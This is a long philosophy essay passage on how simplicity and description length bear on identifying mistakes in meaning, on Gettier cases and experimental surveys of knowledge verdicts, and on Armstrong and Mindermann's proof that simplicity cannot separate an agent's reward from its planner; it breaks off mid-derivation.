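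Requiring a function to match the overwhelming majority of a speaker's answers also allows some strange functions. Berg defines one that gives the quaddition answer on a speaker's *n*th attempt if *n* is prime, and the sum otherwise. Primes make up about 17 percent of the first 1,000 numbers and about 8 percent of the first million, and their share keeps falling toward zero. A speaker who always gives the sum therefore agrees with this function on a growing majority of attempts.

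Berg credits the idea to a more general argument that Guardo published in 2023. Guardo argues that the skeptic's doubt applies equally to old problems, not only to new ones as Kripke's story suggests. Suppose that a speaker has answered 125 to 68 + 57 many times. Those answers all fit a function that matches addition up to today and gives 5 from now on, so they can't show that 125 is still the right answer. Dispositions don't help unless they distinguish one date from another, and then a dispositionalist has to explain what makes a disposition concern a particular date.

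Choosing the simplest fit easily rules out these inventions. A function that changes on a certain date needs a clause stating the date, and the clause doesn't improve the fit with anything the speaker has said. Quaddition also takes longer to define than addition and fits no better. Tom's operation is a harder case because its extra clause does improve the fit.

### All of a speaker's dispositions together

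So far, the examples have covered only Tom's dispositions to answer sums. He also counts, compares piles of coins, and says things about numbers. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman argues that Kripke refuted only theories that tie a word's meaning to one particular disposition. Jackman defends the view that all of a speaker's uses and dispositions contribute to what the speaker means. On this view, the right interpretation makes the best sense of everything the speaker accepts as true, giving more weight to central beliefs than to peripheral ones. No single use is guaranteed to be correct, because a use counts as a mistake if it conflicts with more firmly entrenched uses.

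Jackman's example is a speaker who, in poor light, calls a distant raccoon a "cat". The same speaker would call it a "raccoon" from closer up in better light, and would also agree that cats don't turn into raccoons when someone approaches them with a lamp. Together, these two dispositions outweigh the disposition to call the animal a "cat".

The approach works well for Tom, whose method gives 10 for 19 + 1. Presumably he would also say that 20 comes after 19 and that adding one to a number gives the next number. If he put 19 coins with 19 others and counted them, he would reach 38. If "+" means addition for him, his beliefs about counting and his coin count are correct, and only his written answers to carry problems are wrong. If it means addition without carrying, those written answers are right, but he is wrong about what adding one does. Facts about counting are more central to his thinking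 than his written sums, so Jackman's view supports interpreting "+" as addition.

The shortest description of all this behavior would still not identify any mistakes, because it could state one rule for Tom's counting and another for his written sums, with no exceptions to either. The written sums are mistakes only if we also assume that "+" stands for a single function that should match counting, and that counting has priority where the two differ. Jackman leaves open whether an interpretation should maximize truth, rationality or what is typical of human psychology, and different choices could lead to different lists of mistakes.

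Jackman also accepts that if a speaker's most entrenched dispositions all fitted quaddition, the speaker would mean quaddition, a consequence many people will find uncomfortable. Similarly, if Tom never counted anything, or if he skipped numbers when counting so that his counts matched his sums, his failure to carry would not conflict with any of his other dispositions. On this view, a systematic pattern in a speaker's answers can therefore count as a mistake only if it leaves some of the speaker's other dispositions untouched.

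### Correction by other people

Teachers normally compare a pupil's answers with their own rather than inspect all of the pupil's dispositions. This comparison is central to the account that Kripke develops on Wittgenstein's behalf. People may say that Jones means addition by "+" if Jones agrees with them in enough cases, especially simple ones. Jones's wrong answers must also be recognizable as computational errors made while following roughly the same procedure as everyone else. Answering 28 to 19 + 19 counts as such an error, but answering 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't.

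By this test, Smith means addition and makes mistakes, which is the result we wanted. The test relies on the answers of the people around her, not just her own. Kripke offers it as an account of when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, not as a fact about Smith that would satisfy the skeptic.

Some philosophers went further and held that correct use simply is agreement with the community. On this view, a community can correct its members, but there is no standard by which the community itself could be wrong. Boghossian traces the most developed version to a 1980 book by Crispin Wright, who seems to have abandoned it since.

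Boghossian objects that if one person mistakes a cow in the dark for a horse, 17,000 similar people probably will too, because bad light and good disguises affect similar minds in similar ways. The community is therefore disposed to call such cows "horses", and if its dispositions determine meaning, "horse" means *horse or cow* for everyone. A defender could reply that the same people would correct themselves in daylight. But that gives their daylight dispositions priority over their dispositions at night, and the appeal to the community was supposed to make that kind of selection unnecessary.

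Correction by other people therefore works when they don't make the same mistakes. It works for Smith because her neighbors carry. In a village where nobody carries, everyone would mark 28 as the correct answer to 19 + 19, and adding more villagers would only make the agreement look more convincing. If the villagers then combined two baskets of 19 eggs and counted 38, they would have a reason to reconsider, but it would come from the counting and not from their agreement about sums.

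### Simplicity applied to selected cases

Pérez Otero combines dispositions with simplicity to deal with the speaker who forgets to carry. A speaker means addition by "+", on this proposal, if three things are true:

- In normal conditions, the speaker is inclined to give the sum in *basic cases*, the paradigm problems that anyone who has learned to add gets right.
- The speaker doesn't believe that the operation is defined for only some of the natural numbers.
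- Addition is the simplest mathematical operation that extends this inclination to all the remaining cases.

Tom's errors lie outside the basic cases, so they don't affect what he means. What he means depends on the easy sums he gets right, and addition is supposed to be their simplest extension. The same clause covers numbers too large for anyone to add. Pérez Otero also says that the boundary between basic cases and the rest can be gradual, and that mistakes become more likely further from the basic cases.

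The proposal gives the right result for Tom only if addition is simpler than the other rules that fit the basic cases. If those cases are single-digit sums and two-digit sums without a carry, another rule also gets all of them right. It adds each column separately, writes the leftmost total in full and keeps only the last digit of the others, which gives 15 for 8 + 7 and 37 for 23 + 14. Which rule is shorter depends on the language used to state them, as with the page of ten sums. Pérez Otero follows Lewis in treating simplicity as an objective feature of properties and operations, which would make the same rule simpler whatever the language, but doesn't offer a way to measure it.

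A single carry problem among the basic cases, such as 19 + 1 = 20, would exclude the column rule in any language. The choice of basic cases therefore matters more than the measure of simplicity. An objection from Javier González de Prado shows how much this choice matters. Someone might agree with us about basic sums but differ systematically about harder ones, and not through carelessness. This person seems to be correctly following a different rule, but the proposal appears to imply that they mean addition and keep getting it wrong.

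Pérez Otero replies that basic cases can vary between speakers. Some of the harder sums are basic for this person, so the simplest extension is no longer addition. The reply saves the proposal, but it means that two pupils could give identical answers to every sum and still mean different things, solely because carry problems are basic for only one of them. Pérez Otero thinks this difference has an objective basis in the speakers' innate and acquired nature, but admits that we can probably explain what a basic case is only by giving examples, because any definition would be circular.

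Pérez Otero prefers a version of the proposal that adds history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts exist partly as a result of having pumped blood. Similarly, a pupil's inclination to give sums may have survived partly because it produced the right answers while the pupil was learning. This gives a way to tell the two pupils apart. Tom's teacher ticked 37 for 23 + 14 and would have crossed out 62 for 45 + 27, whereas the teacher of a pupil learning to add without carrying would have ticked 62. But the history helps only because it includes the teacher's judgments of which answers were right.

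James Shaw's 2023 book on Wittgenstein also relies on selected cases. According to *Wittgenstein on Rules*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shaw holds that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications we make". Regularity here is the ordinary notion that a schoolchild understands, and it doesn't depend on Lewis's metaphysics. Shaw identifies the clearly good applications by how people respond to one another's uses of a word, including their approval, disapproval, expectations and frustrations.

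The review objects that existing uses can have a regular continuation only if we already take them to pick out part of a function, and the skeptic wants an explanation of how they do that. In *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), Oskari Kuusela questions whether regularity is independent of the rule. Kuusela cites Wittgenstein's pupil who is told to keep adding two, writes 1000, 1004, 1008, and insists that this is going on in the same way. What counts as "the same" depends on the rule one has in mind.

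These objections matter most to someone who wants to explain meaning from scratch. A teacher who only wants to know which of Tom's answers are mistakes has a narrower problem with Shaw's proposal. Tom approves of 62 and his teacher doesn't, so the teacher needs to know whose approval counts. People can also be systematically wrong about the uses they approve of, just as they can about the uses they make. In the village where nobody carries, everyone approves of 62, so under the proposal it is a clearly good application, and addition no longer continues the good applications.

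Pérez Otero and Shaw both set the doubtful uses aside before using simplicity or regularity to extend the remaining ones, whereas MDL gives every label equal standing. Their proposals can therefore count a systematic mistake as a mistake, but they identify it by selecting which uses to keep.

Kripke's objections to simplicity point to the same difficulty. He argues that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if we already understand what each one states. "Tom means addition and keeps making a mistake" and "Tom means something else and gets it right" predict the same answers to every sum. Before we can ask which is simpler, we need to know what makes them different. Pérez Otero answers that the proposal is to find the operation that most simply extends a disposition, not to compare hypotheses about meaning. This is a fair answer if we have some way of choosing which dispositions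 to extend.

In a footnote, Kripke imagines that brain scientists use some defined measure of simplicity to find the simplest program roughly compatible with a speaker's brain. To their surprise, the program computes a function other than addition. Kripke doubts this would show that the speaker never meant addition. Pérez Otero agrees, but denies that a theory based on dispositions and simplicity implies that it would. We can truly say that our word "plus" refers to plus, whatever the scientists find, and the theory implies only that people with very different dispositions would have meant something else by it. But Tom can also say that his "plus" refers to plus, and we would still not know whether the function he means gives 62 or 72 for 45 and 27.

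Dispositionalists appealed to ideal or normal conditions to exclude speakers' mistakes. Choosing the simplest fit can exclude random slips without any prior standard of correctness. With enough cases, though, the simplest fit tends to reproduce a systematic mistake, unless someone has already removed the affected cases or given them less weight.

### Whether speakers' own corrections settle the matter

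If someone shows Tom that his method gives 10 for 19 + 1, he will probably see that something is wrong. Suppose he then goes back to 45 + 27, changes 62 to 72, and says he forgot to carry. A pupil who had learned a separate operation, addition without carrying, would have given the same answers as Tom at first but would see nothing to correct in 19 + 1 = 10.

Berg explains why such reactions are evidence about meaning. Suppose someone calls a distant horse a "cow" because of a false belief about what cows look like, then learns what they do look like and withdraws the statement. If the speaker had meant *cow or horse* by "cow" all along, the statement would have been true and the speaker would have had no reason to withdraw it. Withdrawing it makes sense only if the speaker meant *cow*.

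Berg uses the speaker's withdrawal of the statement as an argument against dispositionalism, since the speaker was earlier disposed to apply the word to horses too. Jackman can use the same behavior to defend dispositionalism, because a readiness to withdraw a statement is also a disposition. In a note, Jackman favors interpreting speakers so that the sentences they would still accept after an idealized revision of their own beliefs are true. Berg and Jackman disagree about whether the readiness to revise makes the speaker mean *cow* or is only a sign of that meaning, but on either view it counts against interpreting the word as *cow or horse*.

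Corrections can also be wrong. A pupil may change a right answer to a wrong one because a confident adult looked doubtful. To please the teacher, a pupil may also agree to carry from now on, which would be changing the rule rather than admitting an error. What the pupil says about the earlier answers can help to tell these two apart, since someone who has only changed rules has no reason to call the old answers wrong. If we count only the corrections that a speaker would make with full information and clear thinking, we again need to say what ideal conditions are, and Boghossian's argument about background beliefs applies to them too.

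Adding the corrections to the labeled usage doesn't by itself make MDL choose addition. If the record contains both Tom's first answers and his revised ones, its shortest description will state both rules, with dropped carries for the first answers and addition for the revised ones. Someone still has to decide that the revised answers take priority, and a good reason to do so is that Tom himself gives them priority. We ordinarily accept what speakers tell us about their own meaning unless we have a special reason for doubt, and Tom doesn't have to infer from his past answers that he was trying to add.

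Self-correction can therefore distinguish the two pupils, because it shows which answers each would give up. But it only covers mistakes that the speaker has been prompted to notice, or would notice if prompted. If Tom saw the result for 19 + 1, recounted the coins, listened to his teacher and still defended 62, his corrections would give us no reason to say that he meant addition.

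## Surveys of verdicts on knowledge, and the case for discounting some of them

Philosophers have been reconsidering their use of the word "know" for more than sixty years, and nearly all of them still give the same verdict on one group of cases. A verdict is a judgment about whether a concept applies to a described case. If a verdict were a mistake only when the speaker corrected it, these verdicts would be correct, because the philosophers who give them stand by them. A few philosophers argue that the verdicts may be mistakes anyway.

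The verdicts count against the simple theory that knowledge is justified true belief (JTB). According to JTB, someone knows something exactly when they believe it, it is true, and they have good reasons to believe it. The reasons don't have to guarantee the truth, so a justified belief can be false.

Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* retells one of them. Smith and Jones are candidates for a job. Smith has good reason to think that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified and true, but most philosophers judge that he doesn't know it, because it is true by luck.

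Cases with this structure are called Gettier cases. Turri's *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* gives a recipe for making them, which starts with a justified belief, adds bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adds good luck that makes it true after all. For example, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and concludes that her husband is home. The man is his brother, who she had no reason to think was in the country, but her husband is dozing in another chair out of her sight. Most of the theories that replaced JTB add a condition that excludes such luck.

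### Balancing verdicts against naturalness

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, defends the possibility that Smith and Mary do know. He relies on David Lewis's idea that a word refers to whatever best balances fit with people's use against naturalness. JTB fits the Gettier verdicts badly, but it explains knowledge with three simple and significant properties. If its rivals fit only slightly better and are much less natural, "knows" could refer to justified true belief even though speakers deny it. Weatherson thinks this is "possible (although perhaps not likely)".

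Shared mistakes of this kind have precedents. Weatherson argues that people who called whales fish were wrong, even when everyone around them agreed. Gilbert Ryle thought that ordinary actions such as scratching one's head were neither voluntary nor involuntary, since we rarely call an action voluntary unless something about it is suspect. Paul Grice replied that such actions are voluntary, but that there is usually no point in saying so. Grice's account contradicts some verdicts, but it is simpler than Ryle's and explains those verdicts with principles of conversation that we need anyway.

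Some common opinions about knowledge must also be false, because they contradict one another. Weatherson lists four that many people find plausible:

- People with the same evidence know the same things.
- We know many things about the world around us.
- Some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, but few true beliefs about the world around them.
- Whatever anyone knows is true.

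The first three imply that the deceived people know what we know about the world. Since most of what they believe about it is false, this contradicts the fourth, so no theory can fit all four. This doesn't show that the Gettier verdicts in particular are wrong, but it does mean a theory of knowledge can't be rejected merely for contradicting something that seems true.

One objection is that anyone who starts saying "Mary knows" has changed the meaning of "knows". Weatherson replies that highly natural properties are rare, so the use of a word can change a lot while the same property remains the best candidate for its meaning. He suggests that the repeated failure to define knowledge shows that there are few natural properties near our use of "knows". If so, people who disagree about whether Mary knows can mean the same thing by the word, and one side is wrong.

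This reply requires comparing how natural different concepts are, which Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, thinks we may be unable to do. It is hard to say whether justified true belief (JTB) is more natural than true belief produced by a reliable process, and hard to think of an investigation that would tell us. Weinberg and Stephen Crowley also raised the possibility that the most natural candidate is knowledge itself, not defined in terms of anything else. In a language with a basic word for knowledge, that candidate would both have a shorter description than JTB and fit the Gettier verdicts.

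JTB may also be less simple than it looks. Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson that it combines two unrelated kinds of belief, those whose justification is connected to their truth and those where the two coincide by accident. Weatherson found the argument compelling, at least at first sight. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, reports a more formal version. It assumes that anyone with a justified belief in *q* also has a justified belief in "*p* or *q*". If *p* is true and *q* is false, JTB counts the belief in "*p* or *q*" as knowledge, because *p* makes it true and the justification for *q* justifies it. Conversely, any justified true belief *p* is equivalent to "*p* or *p*". In models with this assumption, JTB therefore implies that a person knows exactly the propositions equivalent to "*p* or *q*" where *p* is true and the person justifiably believes *q*, however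 unrelated the two are. Williamson acknowledges that the assumption may be unrealistic, but takes the result as a sign that JTB describes an artificial category.

Turri objects to Weatherson on different grounds. Another theory adds to JTB the condition that the justification must be undefeated, which roughly means that no fact the person is missing would undermine it. Turri considers this theory more systematic than JTB because it relates knowledge to one more important concept, and it also gives the usual verdicts on standard Gettier cases. But if every added condition makes a theory more systematic because it mentions another concept, longer theories will always do better on that criterion, which makes it a poor check on complexity.

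### More noise, simpler curves

Weinberg's own case for keeping JTB in contention draws on the economist Robin Hanson's 2002 treatment of ethics as curve-fitting, not on naturalness. In Hanson's treatment, people's moral judgments about particular cases are the data points and moral principles are the curves. Weinberg's motto is "more noise means simpler curves", meaning that the larger the errors we expect, the more we should prefer the simpler of two curves. Large errors scatter the points, which makes it hard to tell a real bend in the underlying curve from an accidental one.

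The theory that knowledge is justified true belief (JTB) is a simpler fit to people's verdicts about knowledge than a theory that adds a condition about luck. Weinberg accepts that these verdicts are reliable on the whole and that most people deny knowledge in Gettier cases. Weinberg argues only that we don't know enough about how to weigh simplicity against fit to rule JTB out.

Even highly reliable verdicts can include mistakes. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that is right 95 percent of the time about whether a sample is an acid or a base, and that always repeats its first answer for a given sample. It tests fifteen samples, and every possible pattern of acids and bases was equally likely beforehand. The probability that all fifteen readings are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. The probability that exactly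 one or two are wrong is slightly higher, about 50 percent. Likewise, a theory that perfectly fits fifteen equally reliable verdicts could be more likely than not to reproduce at least one mistake. The calculation doesn't identify which verdict to reject, though, and the pattern that matches every reading is still more likely than any other single pattern. To override a particular verdict, we need a reason to think that the simpler theories were more probable to begin with, or that this verdict is less reliable than the rest.

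### What the surveys found

Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich seemed to have found such a reason in 2001, when they reported that Gettier verdicts varied between cultures. Their Asian respondents split almost evenly over whether the person in the case knows. Later researchers failed to replicate the difference, including Kim and Yuan, who reused the study's car case in 2014. Weinberg now accepts that the reported variation wasn't real.

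Edouard Machery and colleagues later tested two Gettier cases in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. The share of people attributing knowledge was well below half for both cases in every country. People outside the United States attributed knowledge somewhat more often in a case about a hospital patient than in the other, similarly structured case. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* describes Machery's overall findings as showing negligible variation between demographic groups and small to moderate effects from the order and framing of the cases.

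Those effects are part of what Weinberg means by noise. People were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they had just read about a justified false belief. They were also less inclined to deny it when someone read the correct time from a stopped clock than when a similar lucky belief came from another person's testimony. In another study, by Turri and colleagues, answers depended on what made the belief true in the end. Many people still said that a pen's owner knew there was a pen after someone secretly swapped it for a nearly identical one, but very few attributed knowledge when an unrelated fact made the belief true.

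Moral judgments affect the verdicts too. Several experiments found that people are more willing to say that someone knew an action would have a side effect if the side effect was bad, and in some of them a majority attributed knowledge even in a Gettier case. Turri describes a thought experiment that elicits a similar response. Bad Mary has implanted a device in her husband that gives him painful shocks, but only when he is home. She sees a man in his chair, wrongly takes him for her husband, and triggers the device. Her husband, dozing out of sight, screams. Turri finds it intuitive that she knew she was electrocuting him, and so knew that he was home. But her evidence when she triggered the device was the same as the original Mary's, so one of the two verdicts is wrong unless a person's wickedness can affect what she knows.

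The best-known disagreement between philosophers and other people concerns fake barns. Henry is driving through the country and correctly identifies a barn, unaware that nearly every other "barn" in the county is a papier-mâché imitation. Many philosophers took this as a clear case of justified true belief without knowledge, although others disagreed. Lay people often say that Henry does know, and Weinberg finds very little evidence that they generally think people in such cases lack knowledge. Agreement on a verdict in the philosophical literature may therefore depend on who was asked.

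A British replication, *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, shows how much the figures vary. It reused three cases from earlier research: an ordinary case of knowledge, a Gettier case and a case of false belief.

| Case | Type | Attributed knowledge originally | Attributed knowledge in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Knowledge | 88% of 51 | 74% of 128 |
| Watch | Gettier case | 72% of 47 | 72% of 132 |
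| Banknote | False belief | 11% of 46 | 43% of 127 |

In the replication, people attributed knowledge in the Watch case almost as often as in the ordinary one, but only 25 percent did so in Car, another Gettier case. Strangely, 43 percent attributed knowledge in Banknote, where the belief is false, though hardly anyone who thinks about it believes that a person can know something false. They may have misread the case or been describing it from the character's point of view, and either way, a survey answer isn't always a considered verdict.

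### What noise can and cannot do

Description length gives Weinberg's motto a more exact form. Suppose a code expects a share ε of verdicts to depart from whatever rule it states, and a share *d* of people deny knowledge in a certain Gettier case. Adding a clause to JTB that denies knowledge in such cases saves, on average,

(2*d* − 1) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits

for each verdict on them. If 95 percent deny knowledge and ε is 5 percent, that is 3.8 bits, so a 100-bit clause pays for itself after about 26 verdicts. Now take the figures from the British survey. In the Car case 75 percent denied knowledge, and in the ordinary case, Book, 26 percent departed from the expected verdict. With *d* = 0.75 and ε = 0.26 the saving falls to 0.75 bits, and the clause pays for itself after about 130 verdicts.

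Noise therefore favors JTB for longer, as Weinberg argues, but it only delays the added clause. The clause would save nothing if people split evenly on Gettier cases, but most of these cases don't divide people evenly.

Weinberg also argues that Gettier cases deserve little weight because they are rare and odd. We seldom know both how someone reached a belief and what unexpectedly made it true. Rarity also means that more verdicts are needed before a fitted theory includes the clause. If one verdict in a thousand concerned a Gettier case, it would take about 130,000 verdicts to include the same clause. But philosophers and survey designers have deliberately collected Gettier cases, so a theory fitted to their collection will include the clause after far fewer verdicts than one fitted to everyday talk.

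Only 28 percent of respondents denied knowledge in the Watch case, so a clause that denies it in every Gettier case would add about 0.66 bits per Watch verdict to the description. The shortest description of lay verdicts would need to separate cases like Car from cases like Watch, possibly by how closely what makes the belief true resembles what the person had in mind. Weinberg doubts that anyone would want such a resemblance in a theory of knowledge. With enough survey data, the simplest fit might match neither JTB nor what most philosophers mean by knowledge.

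### Errors that everyone repeats

Williamson's argument starts from a different kind of error. Joshua Alexander and Weinberg call a method *error-fragile* if a single mistake is liable to have catastrophic results. A scientific community that permanently discarded a theory after one contrary observation would be error-fragile, and Williamson thinks philosophers come uncomfortably close to this when they discard theories over one thought experiment. Philosophers do check each other's verdicts, but that catches only personal slips, just as repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a flaw in its design.

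Williamson attributes many such mistakes to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that people use without noticing and that usually work. One is to ignore small changes. People sensibly assume that a man who wasn't bald yesterday isn't bald today, but repeating that assumption every day leads to the conclusion that he never goes bald. The individual verdicts are stable and nearly universal, but they can't all be true.

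If some verdicts are false, a theory that fits them all is *overfitted*, meaning it has become more complicated to match errors. Williamson uses the same example as Grünwald, a polynomial that passes through every point. When new measurements are added, the old curve almost certainly misses them. A polynomial of higher degree passes through all the points, old and new, but usually differs greatly from the old curve elsewhere, especially at extreme values, where the highest power dominates. With each batch of data the curve becomes more complicated and may swing more wildly, and it never settles on the right answer.

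Williamson sees the same pattern in attempts to define knowledge after Gettier. Philosophers added an "and" when a definition let in too much and an "or" when it left something out. New counterexamples followed, and the definitions grew without converging. Scientists avoid this by limiting a model's *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent parameters they can adjust. They accept a looser fit, which makes erroneous data points stand out.

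Williamson admits that counting parameters is a crude measure of simplicity. A sine wave has three, for its amplitude, frequency and phase, while a cubic curve has four. A sine wave with a high enough frequency can pass through points that lie exactly on a cubic, but no scientist would prefer it without some reason to expect waves. One can even pack several parameters into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. Williamson keeps the informal idea that a theory is too flexible if it could have accommodated almost any data, and says that recognizing excess flexibility may depend on experience within a field. That is reasonable advice for a field with a record of successful predictions to learn from, but philosophers who disagree about knowledge have no such record to settle which of their theories is too flexible.

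This argument might seem to support JTB, but Williamson rejects JTB and thinks it already shows signs of overfitting. We readily say that animals and small children know things, and it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. Williamson sets out what a defender of JTB would have to do to blame the Gettier verdicts on a heuristic:

1. Identify the heuristic.
2. Give independent evidence that people use it.
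3. Show that it leads them to deny knowledge in Gettier cases.
4. Explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief, and not to some relation closer to what the heuristic tracks.

Williamson knows of no promising attempt at any of these. He conjectures that overfitting hasn't made philosophers miss a correct definition of knowledge, because there was no correct definition of that kind.

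### When is a robust pattern a mistake?

Williamson is much more willing to overrule ordinary verdicts about "if". In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he says that people judge "if A, then C" with a heuristic, supposing A and asking whether C holds. He argues that the sentence is true whenever A is false or C is true. On that view, "If London is in France, then London is in Asia" is true because London isn't in France. Most people would reject the sentence, and Williamson attributes this to the heuristic. His grounds are better than any yet offered against the Gettier verdicts, because he identifies the heuristic and argues that it sometimes produces contradictions. Still, a contradiction shows only that at least one of the verdicts involved is false, which doesn't establish that people are wrong about the London sentence.

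A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* presses this objection and points to Daniel Rothschild's review of Williamson's earlier book on conditionals. The reader grants that people make mistakes with language but says we can often detect these as departures from competent use, whereas Williamson treats a robust pattern of competent use as the mistake. The reader thinks a theory of a word's meaning should itself explain such a pattern, not leave it to a heuristic. The objection is especially strong for meaning because meaning depends on use, whereas a liquid's temperature doesn't depend on thermometer readings.

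Greco (2025), in *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who follows a simple theory to conclusions that others find incredible, such as that a single hair separates the bald from everyone else. In *Biting Bullets*, Greco explains the attraction of doing this with the roll of a die. A standard model of belief has six possibilities, and learning that the result is prime leaves 2, 3 and 5, each with probability one third. The model can't represent a person who isn't sure whether 4 is prime. We could fit this fact about people by adding possibilities in which 4 is prime, but then the model would no longer give definite predictions about what someone who learns that the number is prime will expect or which bets they will accept.

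According to another commenter on Leiter Reports, Greco's review also points out a tension with Williamson's earlier work. Williamson had argued that a person's evidence is what they know, so all evidence is true. The new book is about "data", some of which are false. The two ideas can be consistent, but the older one doesn't help decide how to treat Gettier cases. The verdict that Mary doesn't know is evidence in the older sense only if it is known, and therefore true, which is what defenders of JTB doubt.

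### Telling a shared concept from a shared bias

The failure to replicate the 2001 results removed one reason to distrust the Gettier verdicts. If people in different countries had disagreed, at least some of them would have been wrong or would have meant something different by "know". But the agreement that researchers found instead doesn't show that the verdicts are right. People will generally deny that Mary knows if knowledge excludes luck and they grasp the concept, but they will deny it just as often if knowledge is justified true belief and human minds share a bias against lucky beliefs. Surveying more people in more countries can rule out local habits, but it can't separate these two explanations.

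Jennifer Nagel suggested to Weinberg that the rarity of Gettier cases favors the first explanation. People have few opportunities to learn how to judge them, so if they respond to the structure at all, their sensitivity to it is probably innate. Weinberg accepts the sensitivity but doubts that it belongs to our capacity to judge knowledge. The moral effect appears in judgments about causes as well as knowledge, which is a reason to treat it as a general influence on thinking and not as part of either concept. Researchers could similarly test whether lucky coincidences affect judgments that have nothing to do with knowledge. If they do, it would be more plausible that the sensitivity to Gettier cases is a general bias.

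In other fields, people discovered shared biases by checking their judgments against something else. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that many people judge a combination of two claims to be more probable than one of the claims alone, which probability theory shows is impossible, however many people agree. Robert Cummins argued that intuitions about cases have no comparable check. Galileo could look at distant mountains on Earth through his telescope and then go and see them up close, but nobody can inspect knowledge directly to see whether the verdicts were right. Ernest Sosa replied that we can't check perception as a whole against anything else either, and we don't give it up. That is true, but as Weatherson points out, we can check sight against touch, and it is hard to see how to divide intuitions so that one kind could test another.

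Theories about what knowledge is for might help us check verdicts about it. For example, some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. If they are right, we could test a verdict about knowledge against judgments about who was entitled to say what. Weinberg would welcome theoretical results that don't depend on verdicts, but warns that philosophers developed many of their current views about knowledge while taking the Gettier verdicts for granted. Agreement between those views and the verdicts therefore supports the verdicts less than it seems to.

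Even if someone found the bias, Williamson's fourth requirement would still have to be met. We can check with a ruler that two lines are equal even when everyone sees one as longer, because a line's length doesn't depend on how it looks. But our shared responses to cases may partly determine what "know" means. If a psychologist traced every Gettier verdict to a rule of thumb about luck, a philosopher could still reply that people recognize knowledge by using that rule.

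## A proof that simplicity does not separate what people want from how they err

A rule of thumb about luck might be part of the concept of knowledge, or it might distort people's judgments about knowledge. Actions raise the same uncertainty, because a habit can express what a person wants or get in the way of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists and machine-learning researchers both try to infer people's wants from their behavior. Economists used data on Danish car ownership and trading to estimate what drivers want, then used those estimates to predict the effects of taxes that Denmark had never tried. Machine-learning researchers, who call the task inverse reinforcement learning, used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

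Both fields usually assume that people choose rationally, apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether favoring short descriptions could replace that assumption.

### Policies, rewards and planners

A *policy* π specifies what a person would do in every situation. A *reward* R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

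Labeled usage has the same form, with the intended concept in place of the reward and the labelers' partial grasp of it in place of the planner. Tom's sums, for example, fit both addition with a faulty carry and a different operation done perfectly.

Suppose a knight attacks Dana's queen in a chess game, and her only two moves are to save the queen or push a pawn. She pushes the pawn and loses the queen.

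| Reading | Reward for saving the queen | Reward for pushing the pawn | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | 1 | −1 | Seeks the higher reward but overlooks knights |
| Wish to lose the queen | −1 | 1 | Always finds the higher reward |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Pushes the pawn whatever the reward |

All three pairs predict Dana's move, but how to help her depends on which pair is correct. A coach would warn her about knights if she blundered, but leave her alone if she wanted to lose the queen.

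Watching more games would not separate what Dana wants from how she errs without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows Dana's entire policy and can therefore predict every move she would make in any position. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the policy regardless, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward. They also cite a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever an assistant does while it knows nothing about the reward, there is some reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

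### The degenerate pairs

It isn't surprising that an observer who assumes nothing can conclude nothing. The usual remedy is to prefer simpler hypotheses, which would help if the pairs that misrepresent Dana were long and contrived. But some of them are very short once we have her policy:

- *The indifferent planner.* The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Dana wants nothing and moves as she does anyway.
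- *The reward for doing what she does.* The reward is 1 for the move that π prescribes in each position and 0 for any other. The planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. Dana is perfectly rational, and none of her moves can be a mistake.
- *The same pair with both signs reversed.* The reward is −1 for the move that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the move with the lowest reward. Dana does the worst thing possible by her own standards on every move.

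Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Reversing both signs in a sensible pair also gives a pair that fits the same behavior. Suppose Dana makes 39 good moves in a chess game and one blunder that loses her queen. The sensible interpretation is that she wants to win and made one mistake. If both signs are reversed, she wants to lose and made 39 mistakes, and the blunder was her only correct move.

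### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Let K stand for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Take any compatible pair (p, R), including the one that correctly describes Dana. A program that produces the pair needs only a short addition to apply the planner to the reward, and the result is her policy. Therefore

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁,

where c₁ is the length of the addition. A program that produces the policy needs only another short addition to turn it into a planner that ignores its input, and to attach a reward of zero. Writing p_π for that planner, we get

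K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

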